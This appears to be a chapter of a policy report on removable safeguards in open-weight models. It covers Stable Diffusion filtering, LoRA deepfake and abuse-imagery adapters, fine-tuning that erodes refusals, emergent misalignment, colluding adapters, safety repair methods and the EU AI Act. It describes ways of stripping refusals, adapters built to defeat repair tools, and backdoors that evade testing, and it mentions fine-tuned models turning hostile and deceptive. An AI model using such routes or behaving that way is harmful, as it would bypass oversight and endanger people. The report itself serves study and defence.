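Image generation is a good test of detachable safeguards because people have had both a removable safety filter and a huge supply of adapters for years. In 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight models that turn random noise into images that match a written description. LoRA works on them as it does on language models. For *Perpetuating misogyny with generative AI* (2026), Wagner and Cetinić collected more than 230,000 models and 40 million user-made images from one sharing site, Civitai.

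### From a separate checker to the training data

The early safeguard was the Safety Checker, a separate program that examines a finished picture and blocks it if it looks harmful. It doesn't change what the model can draw. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) describe the checker as official but optional. They examined 1,141 full models whose makers advertised uses that major sharing sites ban or restrict. Only 45 came with the checker, and eight of those included instructions for disabling it.

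Those makers had strong reasons to remove the checker, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary users. But people who want an optional safeguard may also end up without it. In *Stable Diffusion v2*, a discussion on the fast.ai forum, someone who ran a Twitter bot that posted pictures thought the checker was off by default in version 2.0 and couldn't find out how to add it back.

Version 2.0, released in November 2022, moved the safeguard into the training data. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, the company used an automatic filter from LAION, which had assembled the image collection, to remove adult images. The filter estimates how likely each picture is to be unsafe. A model card on Microsoft Azure for the slightly later version 2.1 gives the cut-off as 0.1 and describes it as conservative. A cut-off that low also removes pictures the filter rates as probably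 harmless.

Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, defended the change by saying that no critic could explain why a model should include both sexual content and images of children, as The Decoder reported. His argument depends on the ability of image models to combine ideas that never appeared together in training. A model that has learned about children and about sexual activity can put the two together. Leaving one of these subjects out of the training data is a much better defence than checking the finished image, because a user can't undo it by switching something off.

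The filter Stability AI used to prevent pictures that harm someone also removed much of the model's ability to draw nudes of imaginary adults. Such a picture harms no third party, so by the report's earlier test it should be the user's choice.

### What version 2.0 cost

Many users were angry. A moderator of Unstable Diffusion, an online community, told The Decoder that nobody stops an artist's brush from drawing certain things and that AI tools should be no different. Creative Bloq quotes a user arguing that the new version couldn't be as good, because Stability AI had removed most of the high-quality images and a model can't create what it wasn't trained on.

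The complaint about quality is hard to test because version 2.0 also had a new text encoder, the part that interprets the user's description. Users found it harder to make pictures of celebrities or imitate particular living artists. Mostaque said that only the loss of sexual content came from filtering the data, and that the other changes came from how the software encodes information, according to Fortune (2022). The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected* says instead that the company had removed famous artists' names from the image labels. Some of the apparent loss probably came from how users worded their prompts, since Stability AI reported that people got much better results within days as they learned new ways to write them.

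However, the company partly relented a few weeks later by releasing version 2.1 with more data and "less restrictive dataset filtering", according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022).

Users also seem to have preferred other versions to version 2. More than two years later, the two most popular Stable Diffusion models on Hugging Face were version 1.5, which predates the filter, and the later XL, with about 5 million downloads a month together. The filter may not be the main reason, because version 2.0 also broke prompts that people had learned to use. But anyone who disliked the filter could keep using the older model, which Stability AI could not recall.

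Stability AI later restricted its models through its usage policy, which from 31 July 2025 prohibited people from using them to generate sexually explicit content. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) announced that, to comply, it was removing the company's core models from the site's image generator. A usage policy can influence a business that runs the models for others, but it doesn't change copies on people's own computers.

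### How adapters put content back

Mostaque pointed out that users could fine-tune version 2 on sexual content. An adapter only has to supply what is missing, because the base model can already render light, fabric, faces and most anatomy. People also build on each other's work. Of the 22,135 models in Wang and colleagues' collection with a listed starting point, 57% were built on one of two families that other developers had derived from Stable Diffusion XL.

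The collection covers eight sharing sites and contains 23,947 models, of which 22,806 are LoRA adapters. The researchers call all of them harmful, a word they use for anything that at least one of seven sites prohibits or restricts. The largest group, with 17,499 models, is sexualised poses, which only three of the seven sites restrict. The collection also includes 9,065 models that may infringe intellectual property, for instance by drawing characters from a film or game. The total is therefore a poor measure of injury to real people.

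Wang and colleagues also tested 170 of the models, using another AI model to rate how harmful the pictures were from 1 to 5. General-purpose base models averaged 3.07. The specialised models averaged 3.42 on prompts about their own subjects, or 3.49 with the trigger words their makers recommended. The comparison is loose because the base models' average covers all the prompts, but the modest gap suggests that many base models could already draw a good deal of this material. The score also doesn't measure the most dangerous thing an adapter adds, the face of a particular person.

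### Deepfakes of real people

A deepfake is a realistic fake picture of an identifiable person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, examined the models that produce them. The researchers collected the public data on every Civitai model tagged "Celebrity". By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 of these, with 14.9 million downloads, and 80% were LoRA adapters. Many of their makers said they had needed as few as 20 pictures to train one, and tutorials advertised a training time of about 15 minutes on a home computer.

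The researchers then labelled 15,349 models from Civitai and Hugging Face by hand, without generating any images. About 2,080 were for making deepfakes, and 96% of those depicted women. Deepfake models made up 7% of the Stable Diffusion sample and 29% of the sample for Flux, a newer model from Black Forest Labs.

Several of these models can depict the same person, so fewer than 34,439 people may be affected. The line between celebrities and private people is also unclear, since some of the "celebrities" were known only from social media and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. About half of the uploaders had shared just one model, but a single account had uploaded 975.

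Download counts don't show what people made with the models. About 14.5% of the celebrity models were tagged "sexy", and well under 1% were tagged "nude" or "nsfw" (not safe for work). The tags probably understate sexual use, because Civitai's rules at the time banned suggestive pictures of real people but allowed models of them. An uploader could comply by showing only innocent sample pictures.

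Some of the demand for new models is visible in "bounties", small payments that Civitai users offer for custom work. In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) examined 4,847 bounties offered between October 2023 and January 2025. They found 323 requests for deepfakes, 289 of them of women. According to Biometric Update's report on the research, 86% of the deepfake requests involved LoRA.

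Ghosh and colleagues classed only 24 of the 323 as sexual, but an adapter isn't limited to the pictures its buyer described. Anyone with a copy of an adapter that reproduces a woman's face can use it to make sexual images of her.

### Child abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity legally permitted to assess child abuse images, considers LoRA a driving force behind the spread of AI-generated ones. According to its report *Harm without limits* (2026), 20 to 30 pictures are enough to make a realistic model of a specific child. In December 2025 the charity's analysts found 202 models on one dark-web forum, including likenesses of known abuse victims, child actors and child sports stars. Its earlier report *The horror and the heartbreak* (2024) describes a forum visitor who asked whether anyone had made a LoRA of "Olivia", the charity's pseudonym for a survivor of rape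 and torture.

In 2025 the charity assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse. It identified 3,443 AI-generated videos, up from 13 the year before. These totals cover every kind of AI tool, not just adapters, and AI material is a small part of the abuse imagery the charity handles. But the evidence of harm is much more direct than anything researchers have found for language models with their refusals removed, because the files exist and the victims are identifiable.

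Sharing sites seem to moderate models for child abuse imagery better than models for deepfakes of adults. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on Civitai designed for photorealistic pictures of minors, and the site reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for abuse imagery. However, Wang and colleagues later classified 1,105 models across the eight sites as depicting minors in sexual contexts, based on the models' descriptions. Both findings could be right if many of those models produce drawings. Site moderation does not cover adapters that offenders share privately.

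### Payment companies and Civitai

Civitai's early attempts to restrict deepfakes had limited success. It banned bounties for depictions of real people in August 2024, but Ghosh and colleagues still found such requests on the site when they wrote their paper. The site's standard warning about real people's likenesses appeared on 86% of the non-sexual deepfake requests they studied but only 58% of the sexual ones.

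Civitai adopted stricter rules when its income was at risk. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that in April 2025 the site banned several kinds of sexual content, stopped people earning money from likenesses of real people and made those likenesses harder to find. It still lost its card processor the next month, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. In *Policy Update* (2025), Civitai then said it would remove every model and image of a real person, however innocent, because payment companies required this to continue talks. It also cited new laws in the United States and Europe. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* describes how another sharing site, Tensor.Art, restricted pornographic and celebrity models that July under similar pressure.

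Wagner and Cetinić found that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people under the bans. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* used their list to find over 5,000 of these, about a tenth, on Hugging Face, where users had uploaded them again under names such as "Test model". More copies surely exist elsewhere, but people can't find these by searching Hugging Face for a woman's name, which should put off some casual users.

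The April rules seem to have had less effect. Civitai gained 451 new models of the kinds Wang and colleagues track in the month of April, and 446 in May. The researchers describe a sudden migration to an archive site that publishes no content rules. They base this on the timing of the archive's April additions, about 79% of which arrived the day after Civitai's announcement. This looks more like bulk copying by archivists than thousands of developers leaving, since the archive consists entirely of links to models first posted elsewhere. Of the archive's 8,318 models in the researchers' collection, 997 were no longer on Civitai but were still available through the archive.

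These figures show that a sharing site can make adapters harder to find even though it can't recall them, but they don't show whether people made fewer deepfakes. Less comfortingly, payment companies set the limits, and neither the users nor the women in the pictures had a say. The companies' pressure also led the site to remove lawful pornography and political satire (two of the deleted models depicted Vladimir Putin).

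### What people gain from image adapters

Most image adapters probably harm nobody. In the sample that Hawkins and colleagues labelled by hand, about 84% of the models were neither for deepfakes nor openly sexual. That figure is too high because the researchers judged sexual purpose from names alone. Ghosh and colleagues, who also looked at sample pictures and descriptions, counted 48% of bounties as sexual. Another 30% asked for fictional characters, and the rest included artistic styles, clothing, scenery, logos and T-shirt designs.

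Adapters also give people without much money customization they could never get from a large developer. A bounty for non-sexual work paid $5.30 on average. No company would retrain an image model for that price so that one person could draw a minor character from an old cartoon, but a hobbyist with a home computer might. Hartford hoped for this kind of variety in language models, and in image models it appeared without any central plan. Unfortunately, the low cost also makes it easy to copy a classmate's face.

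### What carries over to language models

The clearest lesson for language models is that some people remove optional safeguards on purpose and others lose them by accident. An older, less restricted release can also stay popular for years. The resulting models spread through sharing, just as abliterated language models do.

Teaching an image model a new face takes much less training than teaching a language model biology. A face is a small addition to a model that has already seen millions of faces, and every picture of a person shows nearly everything the adapter has to learn. Expertise in biology consists of many separate facts and the connections between them, so a few documents can't supply it. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* took far more retraining than a face does, so what happened with Stable Diffusion is weak evidence against filtering dangerous knowledge out of a language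 model.

Stable Diffusion's adapters are better evidence about how easily users can change a model's refusals and opinions. As with a face, a few examples can be enough to change a model's stance, as Naseh and colleagues found on the subject of Taiwan. A developer should expect users to change refusals and opinions as easily as they change the look of a picture.

People can also judge an image adapter by glancing at its pictures, which helps both good and abusive ones spread. Someone who downloads an adapter that claims to teach virology can't judge it that way, because a wrong laboratory instruction looks much like a right one. A market for adapters that teach dangerous skills would therefore probably grow more slowly, though a few competent people could still make and share one that works.

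## User-made adapters on top of aligned models

Most people who fine-tune a language model want it to summarise meetings, write in a company's style or answer questions about tax law, not to change its safety behaviour. They usually start from a model that already refuses dangerous requests, and they assume that their adapter will leave those refusals intact. The compromise of fixing a safety minimum in the base model's weights and leaving everything else to adapters depends on that assumption.

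### Harmless training that weakens refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave the first well-known evidence that fine-tuning can weaken a model's alignment. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on popular datasets that contained nothing harmful, and both models became more willing to help with harmful requests. Training on harmful examples did more damage, but the effect of harmless ones is more worrying for an ordinary business, which has no reason to expect it. Qi and colleagues imagine a company that fine-tunes an aligned model as a chatbot for high school students, trusts the original alignment and never tests the result.

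They suggest two explanations. The model may forget its safety training as it learns something new, or a long run of examples in which it always helps may push it towards helping with everything.

Later measurements vary a lot. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, trained a LoRA adapter for Llama-2-7B-Chat on about 50,000 harmless instructions. The share of replies to harmful requests that contained no stock refusal phrase rose from 3% to 87%. However, the harmfulness of the replies, which GPT-4 rated from 1 to 5, rose only from 1.06 to 2.25, so many of them probably did little harm. Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, used the same collection of instructions and had another model judge the replies. Harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 0% to between 24% and 32%, depending on the adapter's rank.

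Newer models have held up better. Hsu and colleagues saw a rise of only about 3 percentage points on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with sensible training settings, and Li and colleagues saw harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rise from 1.4% to around 10%. TamperBench still found noticeable damage to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, though it searched for the worst of 40 attempts. In *CSULoRA* (2026), Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues found the effect of harmless data so inconsistent that they added unsafe examples to produce an effect they could study.

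The 2023 warning was right, but not every adapter breaks the model's refusals. The damage depends on the model, the data and the training settings, and a business can only learn how much damage an adapter has done by testing its own version.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can damage more than refusals. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write computer code with security holes. The training examples were all about code, yet the models began to give hostile answers to unrelated questions, express harmful desires and behave deceptively. Researchers call this spread of bad behavior from one narrow task to unrelated ones emergent misalignment.

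Betley and colleagues used LoRA. In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, Cundy (2025) asked whether this contributed to the broad misalignment. Cundy reasoned that a small adapter has limited capacity to learn a new skill, so the easiest way for it to produce bad code may be to strengthen a persona already in the model that would want to write bad code. That persona would then affect the model's answers to other questions too. If this is right, the effect should be weak at very low ranks, where the adapter can't learn much, and at very high ranks, where it can learn the coding task without strengthening the persona.

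Cundy trained three adapters at each of 18 ranks between 2 and 512 on a 32-billion-parameter coding model from Alibaba. Average misalignment did rise with rank and then fall, peaking near rank 50. But only about 2% of answers were misaligned, and most of the effect came from two questions, one about the model's wish and one about making a quick buck. Some other questions showed a different pattern. The effect also persisted at high ranks, where it should mostly disappear according to the theory. Training on "evil numbers" instead of code produced no emergent misalignment in these tests.

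The link to rank is therefore a reasonable guess with little evidence behind it. If it is right, it complicates the case for small adapters. Xue and Mirzasoleiman argued that a low rank protects a model's other abilities because the adapter uses its few directions for safety first. Cundy suggested that the same limited capacity can lead a task adapter to change the model's character. The repair studies by Hsu, Li, Marchenko Breneur and their colleagues mostly used ranks from 8 to 32, so ordinary adapters aren't far from the supposed peak.

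Emergent misalignment also affects the model's honesty and restraint, which refusal tests miss. A company could check that its adapted model still refuses to explain how to make a bomb and never notice that the model now gives customers malicious advice one time in fifty.

### Adapters that are safe only on their own

People often load more than one adapter, such as one for mathematics and one for writing style. *Colluding LoRA* (Ding, 2026) shows that two adapters that each pass a safety test can still remove a model's refusals when loaded together.

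Ding tested a pair of such adapters on each of three chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using a standard set of harmful requests with no trick wording. With either adapter alone, none of the models complied with any request. With both, they complied with 98% to 100% of the requests according to one automatic judge and 80% to 91% according to a second, stricter one. General knowledge scores moved by less than one point, so a user who checked only that the model still worked would not have noticed the change.

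Ding designed the adapters to do this, so the result is evidence about sabotage more than about accidents. When Ding combined each of them with an unrelated coding adapter on the Llama model, nothing dramatic happened. The success rate on a harder set of harmful requests was 16.4% with one and 4.3% with the other, compared with 16.0% for the coding adapter alone. (Without any adapter it was 5.6%, so the coding adapter had done some damage by itself, as Qi and colleagues would have predicted.)

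A site that shares adapters can test each one when somebody uploads it, but it can't test every combination. The number of pairs among N adapters is

N(N − 1)/2

With 10,000 adapters, there are 49,995,000 pairs. Testing every pair on a single machine, at one minute per test, would take about 95 years. There are also about 167 billion sets of three, and 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ sets of all sizes.

Nobody needs to test all of these combinations, though. Someone who loads two adapters only needs to test those two together. But this moves the work from the platform, which has staff and test questions, to users, who probably assume that if two adapters are approved, so is the combination. A company that offers only a few adapters can do the testing itself. With 20 task adapters and five safety adapters, it can test all 100 pairings of a task adapter with a safety adapter in an afternoon or so.

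### How Safe LoRA repairs an adapter

Researchers have tried to repair adapters after training, so that they keep the new skill and lose the damage. Safe LoRA is the best-known attempt. It compares an aligned model's weights with those of an unaligned version, usually the pretrained one, and treats the difference as a map of where alignment is stored. For each layer,

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

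C = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

Multiplying an adapter's change ΔW by C keeps the part that lies along the directions in V and removes the rest. Doing this in every layer would also remove much of what the adapter learned, so Safe LoRA replaces ΔW with CΔW only in layers where the cosine similarity between them is below a threshold τ.

Suppose a layer has only two weights and alignment changed only the first, so that V is the column (2, 0). C then keeps any change to the first weight and removes any change to the second. If an adapter changes the weights by (3, 4), the projection is (3, 0), and the cosine between the two is 0.6. With τ set to 0.35, a value that Hsu and colleagues used, Safe LoRA leaves the adapter's change as it is. If an adapter changes the weights by (1, 4), the cosine with its projection is about 0.24, so Safe LoRA replaces the change with (1, 0).

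If V is a square matrix with an inverse, the exact formula makes C the identity matrix, and the repair does nothing. Hsu and colleagues also give a faster version, VVᵀ divided by the overall size of V, which avoids this by giving the most weight to the directions that alignment changed most. This version also stretches or shrinks what it keeps, so it isn't a true projection, but it worked slightly better in their tests.

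After training on purely harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat failed to refuse 96% of harmful requests. Safe LoRA brought this back to 3%, the rate before training. This is its most striking result, but deleting the whole adapter would have worked just as well because there was no useful skill to preserve.

In a second, fairer test, Hsu and colleagues trained the model to summarise conversations, with some harmful examples mixed in. Its score for matching human summaries rose from 34% to about 51%, but it failed to refuse 45% of harmful requests. Safe LoRA cut that to 9% and kept the summary score at 50% by changing only about a tenth of the layers. For the adapter trained on 50,000 harmless instructions, Safe LoRA cut the failure rate from 87% to 7%. On Llama-3 it had to change about 35% of the layers, and when the training data contained nothing harmful, it lowered the summary score by 1.4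 points and barely improved safety.

Safe LoRA needs an unaligned checkpoint for comparison. This is an unexpected reason to publish the pretrained model, since a business can use it to repair its adapters. The reason isn't decisive, because Hsu and colleagues got similar results with a version of the chat model that had lost its safeguards.

### Three later repairs

SaLoRA works during training instead of afterwards. Li and colleagues ran about 300 harmful prompts with safe replies through the model and recorded the main directions of each layer's output, which they call U. They then fixed a filter in front of the adapter's output:

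adapter's change = (I − UUᵀ)BA

I is the identity matrix, so the filter blocks any change along U and lets everything else through. In the example with two weights, if U is the first direction, a change of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4), whereas Safe LoRA would have produced (3, 0). Researchers evidently don't agree on what a safety direction is, since Safe LoRA tries to protect safety by confining changes to the safety directions, while this filter tries to protect it by keeping changes out of them. This is odd but not strictly a contradiction, because the two methods find their directions in different ways.

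In Li and colleagues' own tests, Llama models trained on harmless data gave harmful answers at most 4.4% of the time with SaLoRA, compared with 9% to 32% with ordinary adapters. SaLoRA also scored slightly higher than ordinary LoRA on average across eight tests of common sense. Its adapter file is twice as large, which hardly matters, but it also has to be used from the start of training, so it can't help someone who downloads a finished adapter.

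CSULoRA goes back to repairing finished adapters, but softens the suspicious part of a change instead of deleting it. It multiplies that part by

γ = 1/(1 + λ), where λ = E_off/(E_on + 0.05E_total)

E_on is the squared size of the part of the change along the alignment directions, E_off is the squared size of the part outside them, and E_total is their sum. The change (1, 4), which Safe LoRA cut to (1, 0), becomes about (1, 0.41), and (3, 4) becomes about (3, 1.56). The real method has no threshold to choose and applies this to a layer's inputs and outputs separately, which gives three suspicious parts, each with its own γ.

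The newest method, NeWTral, uses a trained network instead of fixed directions. In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of adapters for eight fields, such as medicine, law and chemistry. They trained one adapter in each pair on the subject alone and the other on safety examples as well. They then trained the network to translate the weights of the first kind into those of the second. Someone who downloads an unsafe adapter runs it through this network once and needs no training data.

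The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after each repair. The first two columns come from Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, who mixed a small share of unsafe examples into the training data, and the third comes from Arazzi and colleagues.

| Repair | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-4B | Adapters for professional fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6% | 48.9% | 71.4% on pretrained models, 54.1% on chat models |
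| Safe LoRA | 62.1% | 4.0% | 53.7% (pretrained) |
| SaLoRA | 40.6% | 54.6% | 54.5% (chat) |
| CSULoRA | 1.7% | 1.4% | 43.6% (chat) |
| NeWTral | not tested | not tested | 10.5% (pretrained) |

Every method does well in its inventors' tests, but most do badly when others test them. Safe LoRA was useless on one small model and excellent on another. CSULoRA nearly eliminated the problem in one paper but removed only a fifth of it in another. In the first paper, it lowered instruction-following by about 4 points on Llama and did not lower it on Gemma. Nobody outside its own team appears to have tested NeWTral, so its place at the bottom of the last column deserves some suspicion. Safe LoRA assumes an aligned model underneath, but Arazzi and colleagues gave it a pretrained one, so the comparison also isn't quite even.

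They offer a good explanation for the failures. For each field, they measured the change in weights that turned the unsafe adapter into the safe one. The average cosine between fields was 0.028, so the corrections for different fields, such as medicine and law, had almost nothing in common. An unsafe adapter and its own safe version had a cosine of 0.207, which shows that the measure can detect a relationship. A repair that estimates one set of safety directions and applies it to every adapter will therefore miss much of what needs fixing. Refusal may still depend on very few directions in the model's internal activity, but the weight changes that restore it seem to differ from adapter to adapter.

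NeWTral also makes adapters worse at their own subjects. It blends a cautious translator with an aggressive one. Used alone, the aggressive translator lowered scores on questions in the adapter's subject by an average of 23 points, because it turned every specialist into much the same generic assistant. The blend lowered them by 3.7 points. On 14 adapters that other people had published on Hugging Face, NeWTral reduced the share of harmful and coherent answers only from 49.2% to 34.9%. Twelve of the adapters improved and two got slightly worse. Of 1,000 answers, 207 changed from harmful to safe, and 61 changed the other way. A publisher who has the translator can also prepare an adapter to defeat it. One such adapter answered 85% of harmful questions after NeWTral's repair, compared with 2.5% for the same adapter without the preparation.

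### Hosted fine-tuning and downloaded weights

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights. The customer uploads examples, the company trains the model on its own machines, and the customer gets access to the result. When Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, the only training setting they could change was the number of passes through the data.

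That service was easy to abuse. Training on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, made the model comply with nearly any harmful instruction. Inspecting the data would have caught those examples, but training on ten others with no explicitly toxic content had much the same effect. Inspection would also miss harmless data that weakens refusals by accident.

A provider has better options than reading the data. It can add safety examples to the customer's own, which worked better than any repair in Arazzi and colleagues' comparison. Harmful requests succeeded 2.0% of the time, and the adapter kept about as much of its expertise as it did with NeWTral. The provider needs to add enough examples, because Hsu and colleagues found that a handful among 50,000 harmless instructions barely helped. It also has both sets of weights, so it can run a repair like Safe LoRA, and it can test the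 finished model before the customer uses it. Qi and colleagues warn that a malicious customer could defeat such tests with a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. Even then, the provider can monitor how people use the model and shut it down.

The developer can do none of this once users have downloaded the weights. Users can still repair adapters on their own computers, but doing so is voluntary. A hospital that downloads a medical adapter has good reason to repair it, but it lacks the adapter's training data, so it can't use the best method, which is retraining with safety examples mixed in. A site such as Hugging Face could repair adapters as people upload them, which would protect users who never think about safety. Evidence from the 14 published adapters suggests that this protection would be only partial.

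### Loading a safety adapter beside a task adapter

Under Hartford's plan, the base model has no refusals to damage, so safety depends on the adapters people attach. Arazzi and colleagues tested a similar setup by putting their adapters on pretrained models. Across seven models, harmful requests succeeded 69.8% of the time with an adapter trained only on a professional subject, and 1.4% of the time when its training included safety examples. This strongly supports building safety into each task adapter. But Hartford wanted users to choose the alignment separately, which means loading a second adapter alongside the first.

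The closest test of loading a safety adapter beside a task adapter is a repair called RESTA, which Marchenko Breneur and colleagues included in their comparison. RESTA uses the same arithmetic, adding a fixed "safety vector" to a fine-tuned model's weights. It restored most of the refusals, cutting the success rate of harmful requests from 60.6% to 5.2% on Llama-3.2-3B and from 48.9% to 6.5% on Gemma-3-4B. But it also erased the task adapter's gains. On Llama, training had raised the instruction-following score from 73.6% to 83.0%, and RESTA lowered it to 66.5%, below its score before training. The loss on Gemma was even larger.

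A gentler setting might have preserved more of the skill, and the test covered only two small models and one kind of task. Still, a user who combines a tax adapter with a safety adapter could easily end up with a model that is safe but does tax work badly.

Interference is probably less dangerous when it affects an adapter that expresses values than when it weakens refusals. If a tax adapter makes a religious group's model slightly less observant, the group will notice and can complain to whoever made it. Weakened refusals are harder to spot because ordinary users rarely ask the questions that would reveal them. A host can catch both problems by testing each pair of adapters it offers, but people who run the model themselves have to think of running those tests.

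## Legal responsibility after a model is modified: the EU AI Act

A developer who publishes a model's weights can't control what other people do with them, so any law on such models has to settle who is responsible for a model after someone else modifies it. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts most of its duties on the "provider". The provider is the person or organisation that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A person or organisation can be a provider even if they give the model away or are based outside the EU.

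The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. The European Commission addresses this in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

### What the original developer owes

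The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data takes about that many operations. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold as having systemic risk.

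The table draws on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, which gives the text of the Act with amendments up to 27 July 2026, and on the Commission's account of the other duties.

| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | yes | no | yes |
| Documentation for businesses that build on the model | yes | no | yes |
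| A representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | yes | no | yes |
| A policy for complying with copyright law | yes | yes | yes |
| A public summary of the training content | yes | yes | yes |
| Risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | no | no | yes |

None of the duties in the first two columns requires a model to refuse anything. A developer could publish a model below the systemic-risk level with no safety training and still meet all of them.

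To qualify for the open-source exemptions, the developer has to publish the weights and let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. The licence can include proportionate terms against uses that seriously endanger public safety. But a developer whose licence forbids removing the safeguards would probably lose the exemptions, because the Commission wants modification to be unrestricted.

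Few companies are meant to fall in the last column. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code for these models assumed there would be 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. They also warn that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years.

A developer can try to persuade the European Commission that its model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk category, for example because it is less capable than the most advanced models. The Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason, because in its view a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the provider has to keep assessing and reducing.

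Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require them to recall a model from the market, although nobody can recall copies already downloaded.

### The one-third threshold

When the original provider fine-tunes, compresses or merges its own model, the Commission regards the result as the same model at a later stage of its life. If somebody else makes the change, that person becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of when this happens, the Commission compares the computing used for the change with the computing used to train the original:

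C_change > C_original / 3

For many language models, developers can estimate both quantities with

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 covers the arithmetic for reading each token and working out how to adjust every parameter.

Take a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

C_original ≈ 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴

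This is below 10²⁵, so the Act wouldn't presume systemic risk. A third of it is 2.1 × 10²⁴. Now suppose someone fine-tunes the model on 10 million tokens:

C_change ≈ 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁶) = 4.2 × 10¹⁸

That is less than a millionth of the original training compute and 1/500,000 of the threshold. For a LoRA adapter, this figure is an upper limit, since the trainer doesn't calculate adjustments for the frozen weights. To become a provider under this test, the modifier would have to train on about 5 trillion tokens.

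A modifier who doesn't know and can't estimate the original model's training compute uses a fixed threshold instead. For a model without systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²³ floating-point operations, or about 3.3 × 10²². The adapter in the example also falls below this threshold, by a factor of nearly 8,000.

Removing a model's safeguards also takes far fewer than ten million tokens. Qi and colleagues undid the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, and abliteration involves no retraining at all. An adapter can therefore remove a safeguard without making its author a provider. The same is true of an adapter that adds a safeguard, because the threshold depends only on the size of the change.

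### Is the threshold in the right place?

Removing a model's refusals takes so little compute that a test based on the amount of training compute will nearly always miss it.

The underlying principle refers to a significant change in systemic risk, and the one-third figure is only "indicative". The Commission could therefore argue that removing the safeguards from a very capable model changes its systemic risk significantly, however little computing the change used. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* is stricter, describing modifiers as becoming providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original computing. Anyone who relied on that answer would have a reasonable complaint if the Commission later took a different view.

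A high threshold makes sense because a low one would burden ordinary businesses that fine-tune a model with legal duties meant for large developers. A low threshold would also achieve little against people who strip out refusals. A modifier who becomes the provider of an ordinary model only has to document the change, address copyright and summarize the new training data. Doing so doesn't make a model without refusals any safer.

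Crossing the threshold matters much more if the original model has systemic risk, because the modifier then has to notify the European Commission and take on the full set of safety duties. The Commission's reason is that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. That reasoning doesn't extend to small modifications such as removing refusals, which is so cheap and common that the original provider can foresee it.

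### Other rules that may apply

Someone who falls below the threshold can still have duties under other parts of the AI Act. For example, a company that builds a modified model into a chatbot may be subject to the separate rules for providers of AI systems. This could apply to a business like Abliteration.ai if it serves customers in the EU.

The Commission's guidelines cover only the AI Act and do not affect other laws, including those on liability. A person who shares a model designed to make sexual images of children, or who knowingly helps someone plan a fraud, may be committing a crime however little computing power they used. Copyright and data protection law may also apply, and a modifier who ignores the safety terms of a model's licence may be breaching it.

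If a developer uploads a model to someone else's repository, the Commission regards the developer, not the repository, as the provider. A site such as Hugging Face therefore doesn't take on a provider's duties just by storing modified models. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, may still require it to deal with illegal content that people report. But a model that never refuses requests isn't obviously illegal in itself, so most removals will probably still depend on the sites' own policies and on pressure from companies they rely on, as happened at Civitai.

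In hosted fine-tuning, the customer never has the weights. The Commission says that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified a model. A company that fine-tunes a model for customers on its own servers may therefore count as the one that modified it, even though the customer chose the data.

### Planning for removal

For models with systemic risk, the EU also has a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others have to show the Commission this in another way. The code's safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), deals with the removal of safeguards in several places.

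Signatories promise that their safeguards will be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as fine-tuning attacks, and will take account of how the model is released. They have to test these safeguards. When they measure a model's capabilities, they also have to try at least as hard to bring them out as likely misusers would. OpenAI did much the same voluntarily before it released gpt-oss.

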